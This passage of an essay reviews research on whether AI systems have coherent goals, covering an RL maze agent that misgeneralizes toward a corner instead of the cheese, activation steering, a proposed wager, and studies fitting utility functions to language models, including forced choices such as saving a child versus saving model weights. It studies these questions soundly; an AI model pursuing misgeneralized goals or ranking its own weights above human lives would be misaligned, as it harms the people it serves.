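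In 2024 a follow-up study tested the same network in a 15 × 15 maze with no inner walls. Near the edges the mouse still tended to head for the top-right corner, but in the middle it had no clear direction. A mouse with a simple goal of reaching the corner would have headed there from anywhere. Cheese changed the mouse's behaviour nearby but had little effect farther away, even though a simple classifier could detect the cheese from the activations of almost every layer. This fits the idea of a goal that only some situations activate. The study can't provide evidence for the straight-line effect, because the two kinds of distance are nearly the same in a maze without walls. The network also hadn't been trained on empty mazes.

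These findings make the three-way question hard to settle. In October the team concluded that the network has multiple context-dependent goals, which would make "several goals" the right answer. But a mouse that stops short of the corner and drifts in open space could also count as something weirder. Giving each respondent a Brier score is one way to see how much this matters. The score is the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

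| Single objective, several goals, something weirder | Score if "several goals" is right | Score if "something weirder" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.37 | 1.57 |

Which of the top two forecasters ranks first depends on who judges the result. Only the respondent who predicted a single objective does badly either way.

The team left other questions unanswered. Turner had asked whether they could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least three quarters of random mazes by editing no more than 0.01 per cent of the activations. The early respondents put the probability at between 10 and 40 per cent. The team showed that changing one activation, which is well under the limit, often works, but they didn't report in how many mazes it works well enough. Another reader had been 75 per cent confident that the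 team couldn't get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of a very large maze in even a third of attempts. When asked about this later, Turner guessed 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, but he hadn't calculated either figure. He said he had included some questions only to stop readers working out what the team had found.

The biggest gap in the record is the team's own answers. Turner wrote in the questionnaire that they would appear in a retrospective post, and the team repeated the promise when it published the March results, but the retrospective doesn't seem to have come out. A list of later posts that link to the March results runs to April 2026 and includes several follow-ups but no review of the predictions. Later versions of the questionnaire and the results post also omit the promise. Outsiders therefore have only the team's statement, published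 with the result, that it predicted the straight-line effect. There is no reason to doubt this, particularly as the team also reported its wrong guess about fork-to-corner distance, but outsiders can't check how confident the members were or how many of their other predictions failed.

Turner published one set of his own probabilities, which includes his best forecast. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he gave a 60 per cent chance that similar edits could quickly change the values of language models without further training. He lowered this to 35 per cent when other vectors failed in the maze network, then raised it to 65 per cent just before publishing. Adding vectors to a model's activations soon became a common way to steer language models. The forecast was specific and published early, but it was about a technique that would work just as well if shard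 theory were wrong. Turner says he wouldn't have tried the experiment without the theory, which counts in the theory's favour as a source of ideas.

He also argued that the maze network refutes the most confident version of a rival view, that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximize reward in training. The network learned to go to the top-right region, a goal that doesn't maximize reward because the mouse still has to find the cheese among up to 25 squares. Another commenter asked whether anyone held the view in that form. The outsiders' answers suggest that few people following the project did.

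### The wager

The April analysis led to an exchange that came close to a bet. A critic argued that the maze network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The critic predicted that, as systems improve, it will become simpler and more accurate to treat them as consequentialists, which pick whatever actions best achieve a goal. In the maze, this would mean treating the network as simply trying to reach the cheese. The critic expected this view to start beating shard theory "at or even below human-level capabilities", and not only in mazes.

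Turner thought this was wrong and offered to bet on it. He said that shards predicted even GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, better than consequentialism did, and that the same was true of people. He added that an agent made of shards can still think about consequences, but he doubted that such systems search for the best way to achieve one objective that stays fixed across situations.

The critic proposed a test on the maze task instead, using DreamerV3, a more advanced reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains one network to model the environment, another to judge how well things are going, and a third to choose actions. The critic expected it to learn faster and then to find the cheese more often when the cheese could be anywhere. The two of them compared expectations:

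| How often DreamerV3 gets the cheese | Critic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| More than 69% of the time | Expected it | Had no strong view |
| More than 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| More than 99% | 20% likely | Would be very surprised |

Turner said he would read up on the algorithm and give odds if the critic thought they disagreed enough to bet. The critic offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, and pointed out that the code for both the algorithm and the maze task was already available. The discussion ended without agreed odds, and nobody appears to have published a result.

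Anyone who runs the test now must decide which mazes to count. The 69 per cent figure comes from mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork. In many of the others, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a mouse that only heads for the corner will pick it up anyway. Including those mazes would raise the score even if the mouse pursued the cheese no more consistently.

The result might not have changed either person's mind about language models. Turner wrote that it wouldn't much strengthen or weaken the case for applying shard theory to them, since developers train those models with simpler algorithms and improve them largely by adding data and parameters.

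One of the critic's forecasts was checked. The critic predicted that the mouse would get the cheese more than 95 per cent of the time when the network had been trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and included a chart from Langosco's original study, though he had also found a few videos in which that mouse missed the cheese. The critic took such cases to mean that conflicting goals survive only when training is narrow. Shard theory is also consistent with this result, because rewarding the mouse for finding cheese in more places should make the cheese shard active in more places.

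The GPT-4 bet was much further from being testable, because Turner and the critic didn't choose a task, a date or a way of scoring the two views. Turner said that he often didn't know what people meant by a utility-based account of an agent, and that he would consider the predictions of any specific version. Shard theory also needed to be made more specific, since Turner didn't say which shards he thought GPT-4 had or which prompts would activate them.

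## Early findings of inconsistent preferences in language models

When Turner offered to bet on GPT-4 in 2023, psychologists, economists and computer scientists were already giving language models the tests that reveal inconsistent choices in people. None of them set out to test shard theory or the committee model, but their results from 2022 to 2024, on models that are now obsolete, were an early chance to compare both views with the choices models made.

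### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save exactly 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were presented this way, 28 per cent took the gamble. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 per cent took it.

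In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) looked for six human biases in how OpenAI's GPT-3 chose between gambles, and found three. Its preferences depended on whether a choice was worded as gains or as losses. It also favoured guaranteed outcomes over gambles with slightly higher expected values, and it gave more weight to the difference between a 1 and a 2 per cent chance than to that between 41 and 42 per cent.

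In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave GPT-3 the disease problem. Their 704 prompts varied the wording, the population size and the share of people the safe option would save. They also swapped the labels and positions of the options, so that a general preference for option A couldn't produce the framing effect.

| Share saved by the safe option | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
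|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| Half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| More than half | 84.4% | 93.8% |

This result is an example of framing sensitivity, which a veto committee wouldn't show. Shard theory can accommodate it, but doesn't predict that the word "die" would favour the gamble. Human behaviour is the best guide to the direction of the effect, because GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote. Binz and Schulz warn that this text may well have included the famous experiments.

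Not every human bias appeared reliably. Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. For example, they told GPT-3 that the Mississippi was longer than some number of miles, then asked for its length. The estimate moved towards the number about 36 per cent of the time and away from it 11 per cent of the time, but 41 per cent of the answers were gibberish. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no anchoring in GPT-3.

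Later models made fewer mistakes of some kinds. Binz and Schulz had given GPT-3 three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and it got all three wrong. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had overcome errors like these. In April 2026, *CogBias* still reported systematic biases in several language models and located them in the models' internal activations. It did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

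### The order of the options

Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 a puzzle about four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. They asked which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When they listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how the order of answer options affected the accuracy of GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. For each question, they looked for the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84 per cent with the worst orders to 97 per cent with the best, while InstructGPT's ranged from 25 to 99 per cent.

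These gaps overstate how much the models favoured particular positions, because choosing the best and worst order for each question also includes differences due to chance. Someone who answered two-option questions by tossing a coin, once for each order, would on average be right at least once on 75 per cent of questions and right both times on 25 per cent, a gap of 50 percentage points without any position bias.

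Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found some position bias, mainly where a model was uncertain between two or three options. When they asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94 per cent of the affected questions. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to pick its top choice when that came first and its second choice came last, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so with the two positions reversed.

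These were questions of fact, but the same habits can distort a test of preferences. Neither shard theory nor subagent models explain these habits. A committee of subagents would vote the same way whichever order the options came in. Training may have taught a model to favour options in certain positions, but that tendency isn't a value in any useful sense, even if the term "shard" could be stretched to cover it.

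Experimenters can avoid order bias by asking every question in both orders. The bias also seems to have shrunk as models grew. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found it in most of the smaller models tested but not in the larger ones, which had at least 34 billion parameters.

### Budgets and cycles

Economists can look for cycles in someone's preferences by watching them shop. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. In the first, meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and the shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. In the second, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. In each round, the basket from the other round would have cost only 80 points. The shopper therefore chose each basket when the other was cheaper, which is impossible for anyone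 who maximizes a utility function and always wants more of both foods. These choices get a consistency score of 0.8, because they are consistent only if we ignore alternatives that cost 80 per cent or more of the budget.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such decisions. In each set, it divided points between meat and tomatoes, two risky assets, money now and money in a month, or itself and a stranger. They ran each of the four kinds of set 100 times, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs contained no inconsistency, depending on the goods. Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that the average score was above 0.997 in all four cases. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people who took the same test.

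This result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always spent half its points on each good would score a perfect 1. The test also can't detect cycles that appear only across three choices, like the one that three shards with different rankings can produce. Such cycles can't occur with only two goods, because any inconsistency shows up as a direct conflict between two choices.

A low score would not have refuted the committee model either. A committee with one member who cares only about meat and another who cares only about tomatoes would accept any basket that uses up the points, because giving one member more would mean giving the other less. Such a committee could make both of the shopper's choices. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the committee model gave reason to expect.

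GPT-3.5's choices became significantly less consistent when Chen and colleagues stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and also when they offered 11 ready-made baskets instead of a free choice. Changing how randomly the model picked its words made no difference to its consistency scores, so chance doesn't explain the drops.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's choices were less consistent with each other under the new wording. A likelier explanation than a change of shards is that the new wording made it harder for the model to work out what it was buying. A change of shards should mainly change the model's preferences, so we would expect its choices to be fairly consistent under each wording but to reflect different preferences.

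*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. It tested 14 models on 49 elements of economic rationality, including transitivity. In a typical transitivity question, the model has to imagine that it prefers tennis to running and running to swimming, and then say whether it prefers tennis or swimming. The question supplies the ranking, so a wrong answer is a failure of reasoning and isn't evidence of cycles in the model's own preferences. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat random guessing on the test as a whole.

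Other questions did ask the models to make their own choices. For example:

- First choice: $30 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $45.
- Second choice: a 25 per cent chance of $30, or a 20 per cent chance of $45.

The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0. Someone who takes the certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45 must have u(30) > 0.8 × u(45). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45), so they should also prefer the 25% chance of $30 in the second choice, but many people switch to the 20% chance of $45.

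On questions like this, GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14 models, scored 0.08, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When Raman and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning, its score rose to 0.51. The same request raised its score from 0.39 to 0.87 on questions that compared gains with losses. If a few lines of working remove much of an inconsistency, it was probably more a mistake than a conflict of values, though a supporter of shard theory could say that the request activated a shard for careful reasoning.

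Andrews describes 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who found intransitive preferences, or cycles, in language models and built money pumps that exploited them. If those cycles exceed what noise would produce, they count against the veto committee model, which rules cycles out. Andrews also describes a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who still found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, though models that reasoned for longer met the conditions much more often.

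### Asking about values in different words

Moore, Deshpande and Yang had expected language models to be inconsistent about values, and mostly found the opposite. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama. For each model they compared its answers to:

- paraphrases of the same question
- related questions on the same topic
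- multiple-choice and open-ended versions
- translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

They scored inconsistency from 0, for a model that gives the same probabilities to "supports" and "opposes" every time, to about 0.46, for one that flips completely between them. The large models did as well as the human participants or better. These are the scores for related questions on American topics:

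| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A base model has only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The fine-tuned Llama 3 was perfectly consistent about women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some of the apparent inconsistency on euthanasia reflects compatible views, because a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

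Of all the early results, this uneven pattern looks most like what shard theory describes. Fine-tuning may have rewarded the same stance on women's rights across questions, but different stances on euthanasia for different questions. Moore and colleagues couldn't check this because the developers hadn't released their fine-tuning data. The scoring may also overstate how consistent base models' preferences are, since a model that gave each answer a 50 per cent probability on every question would score a perfect 0 without favouring any side.

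Another of their experiments fits poorly with a simple version of shard theory. They added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to each question in a standard questionnaire about values. If naming a value activated the matching influence on the model's choices, the name relevant to a question should have changed the answer most, but unrelated names usually changed it more.

### Dates and credit

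The first findings of inconsistent preferences in language models came too early for shard theory to have forecast them. In September 2022, the same month shard theory's main essay appeared, the pseudonymous AI researcher janus published *Simulators*, an influential essay arguing that a language model is best understood as a system that can play many characters.

| First published | Theory | Evidence |
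|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Wentworth's veto committee | |
| February 2022 | | Jones and Steinhardt on anchoring |
| June 2022 | | Binz and Schulz on framing and option order |
| September 2022 | Shard theory's main essay; *Simulators* | |
| May 2023 | | Chen and colleagues on budgets |
| August 2023 | | Pezeshkpour and Hruschka on option order |
| February 2024 | | Raman and colleagues on economic rationality |
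| July 2024 | | Moore and colleagues on values |

The original version of Jones and Steinhardt's paper tested GPT-3 only for anchoring. They added the disease problem in a later version, which may have come out before or after the shard essay. The order matters little here, because Binz and Schulz had already reported a framing effect in June.

The later studies don't confirm a forecast from shard theory either, because Pope and Turner's essay made no claims about language models. Anyone who extended the theory to language models in late 2022 could have predicted that wording would affect the models' choices, but so could anyone who had read Binz and Schulz.

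Neither Turner nor Pope appears to have cited any of these studies as confirmation at the time. In June 2023 Pope counted the context-dependence of language models as a success for shard theory, but in general terms. When Turner described in 2024 his search for evidence that real AI systems develop several shards, he named the maze network.

Wentworth's committee model predates all of these results but makes no prediction about most of them. It does rule out cyclic preferences, but none of the studies discussed here properly tested language models for these until 2025.

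### Heuristics and characters

The early evidence partly supports Ngo's complaint that shard theory mostly restates the common view of neural networks as collections of heuristics. Jones and Steinhardt ran many of their experiments on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In one experiment, they preceded each programming task with an unrelated, unfinished function whose single line raises a "not implemented" error. Codex's success rate fell from 33 to 6 per cent, and it copied that line into its own answer in 85 per cent of cases. A rule like "continue the pattern above" explains this without any values, and Jones and Steinhardt suggest that Codex may simply tend to repeat structure.

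Supporters of shard theory reply that people who talk of heuristics usually mean shallow statistical rules, not rules that combine until they can plan. That difference is real, but single-question tests can't reveal it, because a model can answer a question without pursuing a goal. The maze experiments were better suited to this because the mouse had to make a series of choices to reach a location.

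The role-play view explains more of the findings. According to janus, a model that learns to predict text learns to imitate whatever author or character might have produced it. The characters can have goals even if the model has none of its own. A model may give conflicting answers to two prompts because it imitates a different character for each, and each character has consistent preferences.

This explains why GPT-3's framing effects resembled human ones, since it had learned to imitate mostly human authors. It could also explain why base models were steadier than fine-tuned ones in Moore and colleagues' study. A base model's answer averages over many possible authors, and rewording a question may hardly change the average. Fine-tuning favours one character with firmer opinions, so when the model's answer does change, it changes more. Both explanations were fitted to results that were already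 known, as were those that shard theory offers.

If janus is right, an inconsistency counts against a model's coherence only when it occurs within one role. Andrews similarly suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, for the practical reason that it isn't clear a weather forecaster and an investment adviser should agree. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker, which may be one reason it was so consistent. Changing the decision maker's age, sex, education or ethnic group didn't affect the model's scores, although a 2025 study found that expert personas made models less consistent.

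An experiment could help to test whether characters or shards better explain a model's choices by varying the speaker and the situation independently. If the choices change with the speaker while the situation stays the same, that favours janus's account of characters. A change with the situation alone favours shards, especially if the new situation resembles one in which training rewarded the new choice.

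### Chance or training history

The best evidence for shard theory would be variation that follows a model's training history, since random variation should have no such pattern.

Codex made one kind of mistake that did seem to reflect its training. Jones and Steinhardt asked it for functions that combine two operations in a particular order, such as squaring the sum of two numbers. It got only 9 of 24 right, and often reversed the order, adding the squares instead. They suspected that this order is more common in the public code Codex had learned from, though they didn't count. The example concerns arithmetic, not values, and the heuristics view explains it equally well, but it shows what evidence linking a model's behavior to its training would look like.

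GPT-4 Turbo's results on medical questions fit shard theory less well. Raman and colleagues found that the model's ability to pick the option with the highest expected utility varied a good deal by subject and was worst when the options were medical treatments. They guessed that fine-tuning had taught it to treat medicine as a sensitive topic. A shard for medical caution should have pushed the model towards safer treatments, but its answers became noisier, with no consistent preference for or against risk.

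*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a better test, which controls the training and covers 32 cognitive biases. The researchers first measured how much the biases vary by chance. They fine-tuned the same base models several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. They then swapped the fine-tuning data between models with different patterns of bias, to see whether each pattern stayed with the base model or moved with the data. The biases came mainly from the base model, and fine-tuning modified them.

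These biases reflect a model's training history, but this gives shard theory only limited support, because heuristics and characters also come from training. If the biases mostly arise while a model is learning to predict human text, imitation is the simplest explanation, and shard theory fits only if correct prediction counts as a kind of reinforcement. The researchers also didn't predict which situations would bring out which bias. They could test such a prediction by rewarding one copy of a model for caution in medical questions and another for caution in financial ones. Shard theory implies that each copy should then be most cautious in the field where training rewarded caution, and somewhat cautious in similar fields.

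## Preferences that grow more coherent with scale: the 2025 result

The early studies mostly tested models on a few kinds of choice, such as gambles, budgets or opinions. In February 2025, a group led by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety asked language models to compare hundreds of unrelated outcomes, then checked whether one utility function could describe each model's answers. It largely could, and the fit was better for more capable models (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Utility Engineering*). This result looks more like what the older view of AI predicted than any other evidence about language models does.

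### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were about the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others were about the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They told it to answer with only the letter, so it couldn't decline or call it a tie.

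The researchers asked each question ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and asked it ten more times. They pooled the answers, so a model that chose one outcome 15 times out of 20 counted as preferring it with probability 75 per cent. By default, the method covers roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on pairs where the model's preference seems close.

To turn these percentages into utilities, they used a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It gives each outcome o a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). Each time the agent compares two outcomes, it in effect draws a utility for each and picks the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

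P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a coffee mug has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6). That is about 73 per cent, or 14 or 15 answers out of 20.

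Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of the pairs, then used them to predict which outcome the model would choose in the others. High accuracy means that a single ranking, plus some noise, describes the choices well. The ranking need not follow a simple principle, because the method gives every outcome its own number. A model with 500 unrelated preferences could score as well as one with a single overriding goal.

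### The trends

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracy of the fitted utilities rose with that score, with a correlation of 0.76. In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
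| Accuracy of fitted utilities on new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |

The second figure for random answers is above 50 per cent because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten.

Preference cycles became rarer as models improved, and the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent of triples. GPT-4o's rate may be higher. The conference version gives only the logarithm of that rate, −1.61, which is about 2.5 per cent if the base is ten.

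More capable models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The researchers asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether the utility of each gamble matched the average utility of its possible results. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was weaker but still clear, at −0.68, when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as when comparing any Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

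Models also answered some open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the ranking isn't purely a product of the A-or-B format, but it still fails to predict a large minority of choices.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. The classifiers performed near chance on a Llama model with one billion parameters and almost as well as the directly fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. The larger model's activations therefore contain information about utility, but the model may not use it to choose. Similarly, the maze network's activations contained information about distant cheese that hardly affected the mouse's behavior.

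Preferences probably grow more coherent with scale partly because larger models have better comprehension of the options. A model with little information about carbon taxes can't consistently rank one against a kayak, and in the 2024 tests of economic rationality the smaller models' answers were often guesses. So coherence could rise with scale even if nothing had reconciled a model's values with one another.

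### Scores since 2025

Newer models score about as well as GPT-4o or slightly better. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1, in German, to compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.8 per cent of the choices. This test was easier than the original because Autenrieth checked the utilities against the same pairs he had fitted them to, and because he wrote the scenarios in good, neutral and bad versions, so many comparisons had an obvious answer.

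*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and scored them on pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent across four subjects (religions, animal species, countries and policies). Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest of the models whose names include their size, reached 93.6 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's because the subjects were narrower than the original 500 outcomes, but they suggest that a model no longer has to be large to score well on this kind of test.

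### What pooling the two orders removes

Soon after the paper came out, readers complained online that some models' choices depended heavily on which option came first. The pooling hides this. Two of the paper's outcomes are saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. Imagine three models that answer like this:

| Model | Chooses the child when the child is option A | Chooses the child when the child is option B | Pooled |
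|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Usually picks option A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% |
| Prefers to save the child | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The second model gives opposite answers in the two orders, but after pooling it looks the same as the model that chooses at random. Its Thurstonian utilities for the two outcomes would be equal, and the result would not show that its choices were predictable.

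Mazeika and colleagues added an appendix arguing that a model which picks the same letter whichever order the options appear in is indifferent, and that the question gives it no other way to show this. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it picked option A in both orders. It took $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Pooling answers from both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models, as we would expect if models mostly default to one letter when they have little preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that position bias occurs mostly when two options have nearly the same utility.

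This is a good answer to the objection that order effects make the preferences meaningless. But it doesn't establish indifference rather than a gap, because Thornley's test requires a small change, and $1,000 and $10,000 are both far from $3,000. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept picking option A at every amount from $2,000 to $8,000, it would look more like the committee that won't trade.

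The pooling matters less for shard theory than it first appears. Reading about the sick child first might activate concern for the child, which would be a real effect of context, but such an effect should depend on the outcomes being compared. In the close comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues examined, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B whatever the subject, which looks more like a habit of favouring one letter than a set of values.

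The same arithmetic would be a serious problem if researchers pooled answers across situations. A model that always put the child first in conversations about medicine and the weights first in conversations about software would also come out at 50 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues mostly avoided this by asking their questions in a single setting, with no surrounding conversation, so their main experiment provides little evidence about whether values vary between settings.

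### Changing the words and the setting

They did vary the presentation in separate checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

One check comes close to testing shard theory. The researchers asked the preference questions after long records of software engineering work instead of on their own. The utilities hardly changed, even as the researchers revealed more of the record. Anyone who expected a coding context to activate different values would have been wrong about these two models. However, the models still had to answer explicit questions about their preferences, so their situation changed less than if they had been making choices while doing the work.

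Other researchers found much larger effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had language models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as more individualist or more collectivist. They gave the model the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. The role clearly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions and had no significant effect on the other three. Asking the model to explain itself before giving a rating also changed the results, sometimes more than the role did.

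Khan and colleagues call such preferences erratic. A shift that follows the role and affects only some values is closer to context dependence than to random variation. It may not be incoherent either, since an applicant and a manager can reasonably want different things from a letter.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A correlation across 500 very different outcomes will stay high as long as the asteroid remains near the bottom and the end of poverty near the top, even if many close comparisons flip. Khan and colleagues studied only close comparisons, between two versions of the same letter.

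The preferences a model expresses can also depend on the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a customer's stated wishes and asked several kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It concluded that assigning one dollar value to each item couldn't reproduce the average answers to all of them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own. But a study that asks only one kind of question, as *Utility Engineering* mostly did, can't detect this sort of conflict.

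### Forced choices and missing preferences

In their best-known example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" every time, but a ranking of countries reappeared when they removed that option.

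One reading is that GPT-4o values the lives equally and the ranking is an artefact of the forced choice. The forced answers must still contain some consistent lean, however slight, because an indifferent agent that picked at random or always picked the same letter would not produce a ranking. Another reading is that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to disown any ranking of nationalities, and the neutral option lets it do so. Shard theory easily fits this second reading, with one learned influence that responds to the neutral option and another that affects its answers when that option is absent. But nobody predicted the result from shard theory, and the explanation needs a shard posited specifically to fit it.

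The finding matters more for the committee model, which is about missing preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, so they conclude that larger models have more complete preferences. A forced choice can't show this directly, because a committee that disagrees has to answer too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their values, they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. "Equal" suggests indifference, while "depends" may mean either a missing preference or clear preferences about fuller descriptions of the outcomes, such as wanting an umbrella only in the rain.

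Letting models abstain doesn't fully solve the problem, because they sometimes give a definite answer when none is justified. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read a list of someone's preferences that didn't settle which of two bundles of goods the person preferred. Two models almost never chose the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered matching questions correctly when the list did settle it. If models overlook gaps in other people's preferences, their confident answers about their own are weak evidence that their own preferences have no gaps.

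### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, they compared work written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking with work written for one in the bottom third. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for.

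The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better and the judges could see differences, since entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons when the prompt urged the model to make an effort. A promise to fund something harmful made the work worse, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries that carried no promise.

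These models had very coherent preferences by the 2025 standard, but those preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. The result supports the distinction between ranking outcomes consistently and pursuing the same goal everywhere, which was the subject of Pope's 2023 forecast. It fits shard theory's picture of an influence that is active when a model answers comparison questions and inactive when it writes a grant abstract, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that the rankings are opinions the model can report rather than goals. Promised rewards for unrelated causes are also unusual, and a model might reasonably doubt that any sponsor exists.

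### One ranking or several

The most direct challenge to a single utility function is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026). In the study, seven open models compared 50 items in each of four subjects: moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on a single ranking obey this rule if every item has the same amount of noise. All seven models broke it more often than chance could explain, even with the wording and option order fixed.

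That doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' version of the utility model, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose x has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while y and z have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. The formula gives these probabilities:

- x over y: 60 per cent
- y over z: 88 per cent
- x over z: 69 per cent.

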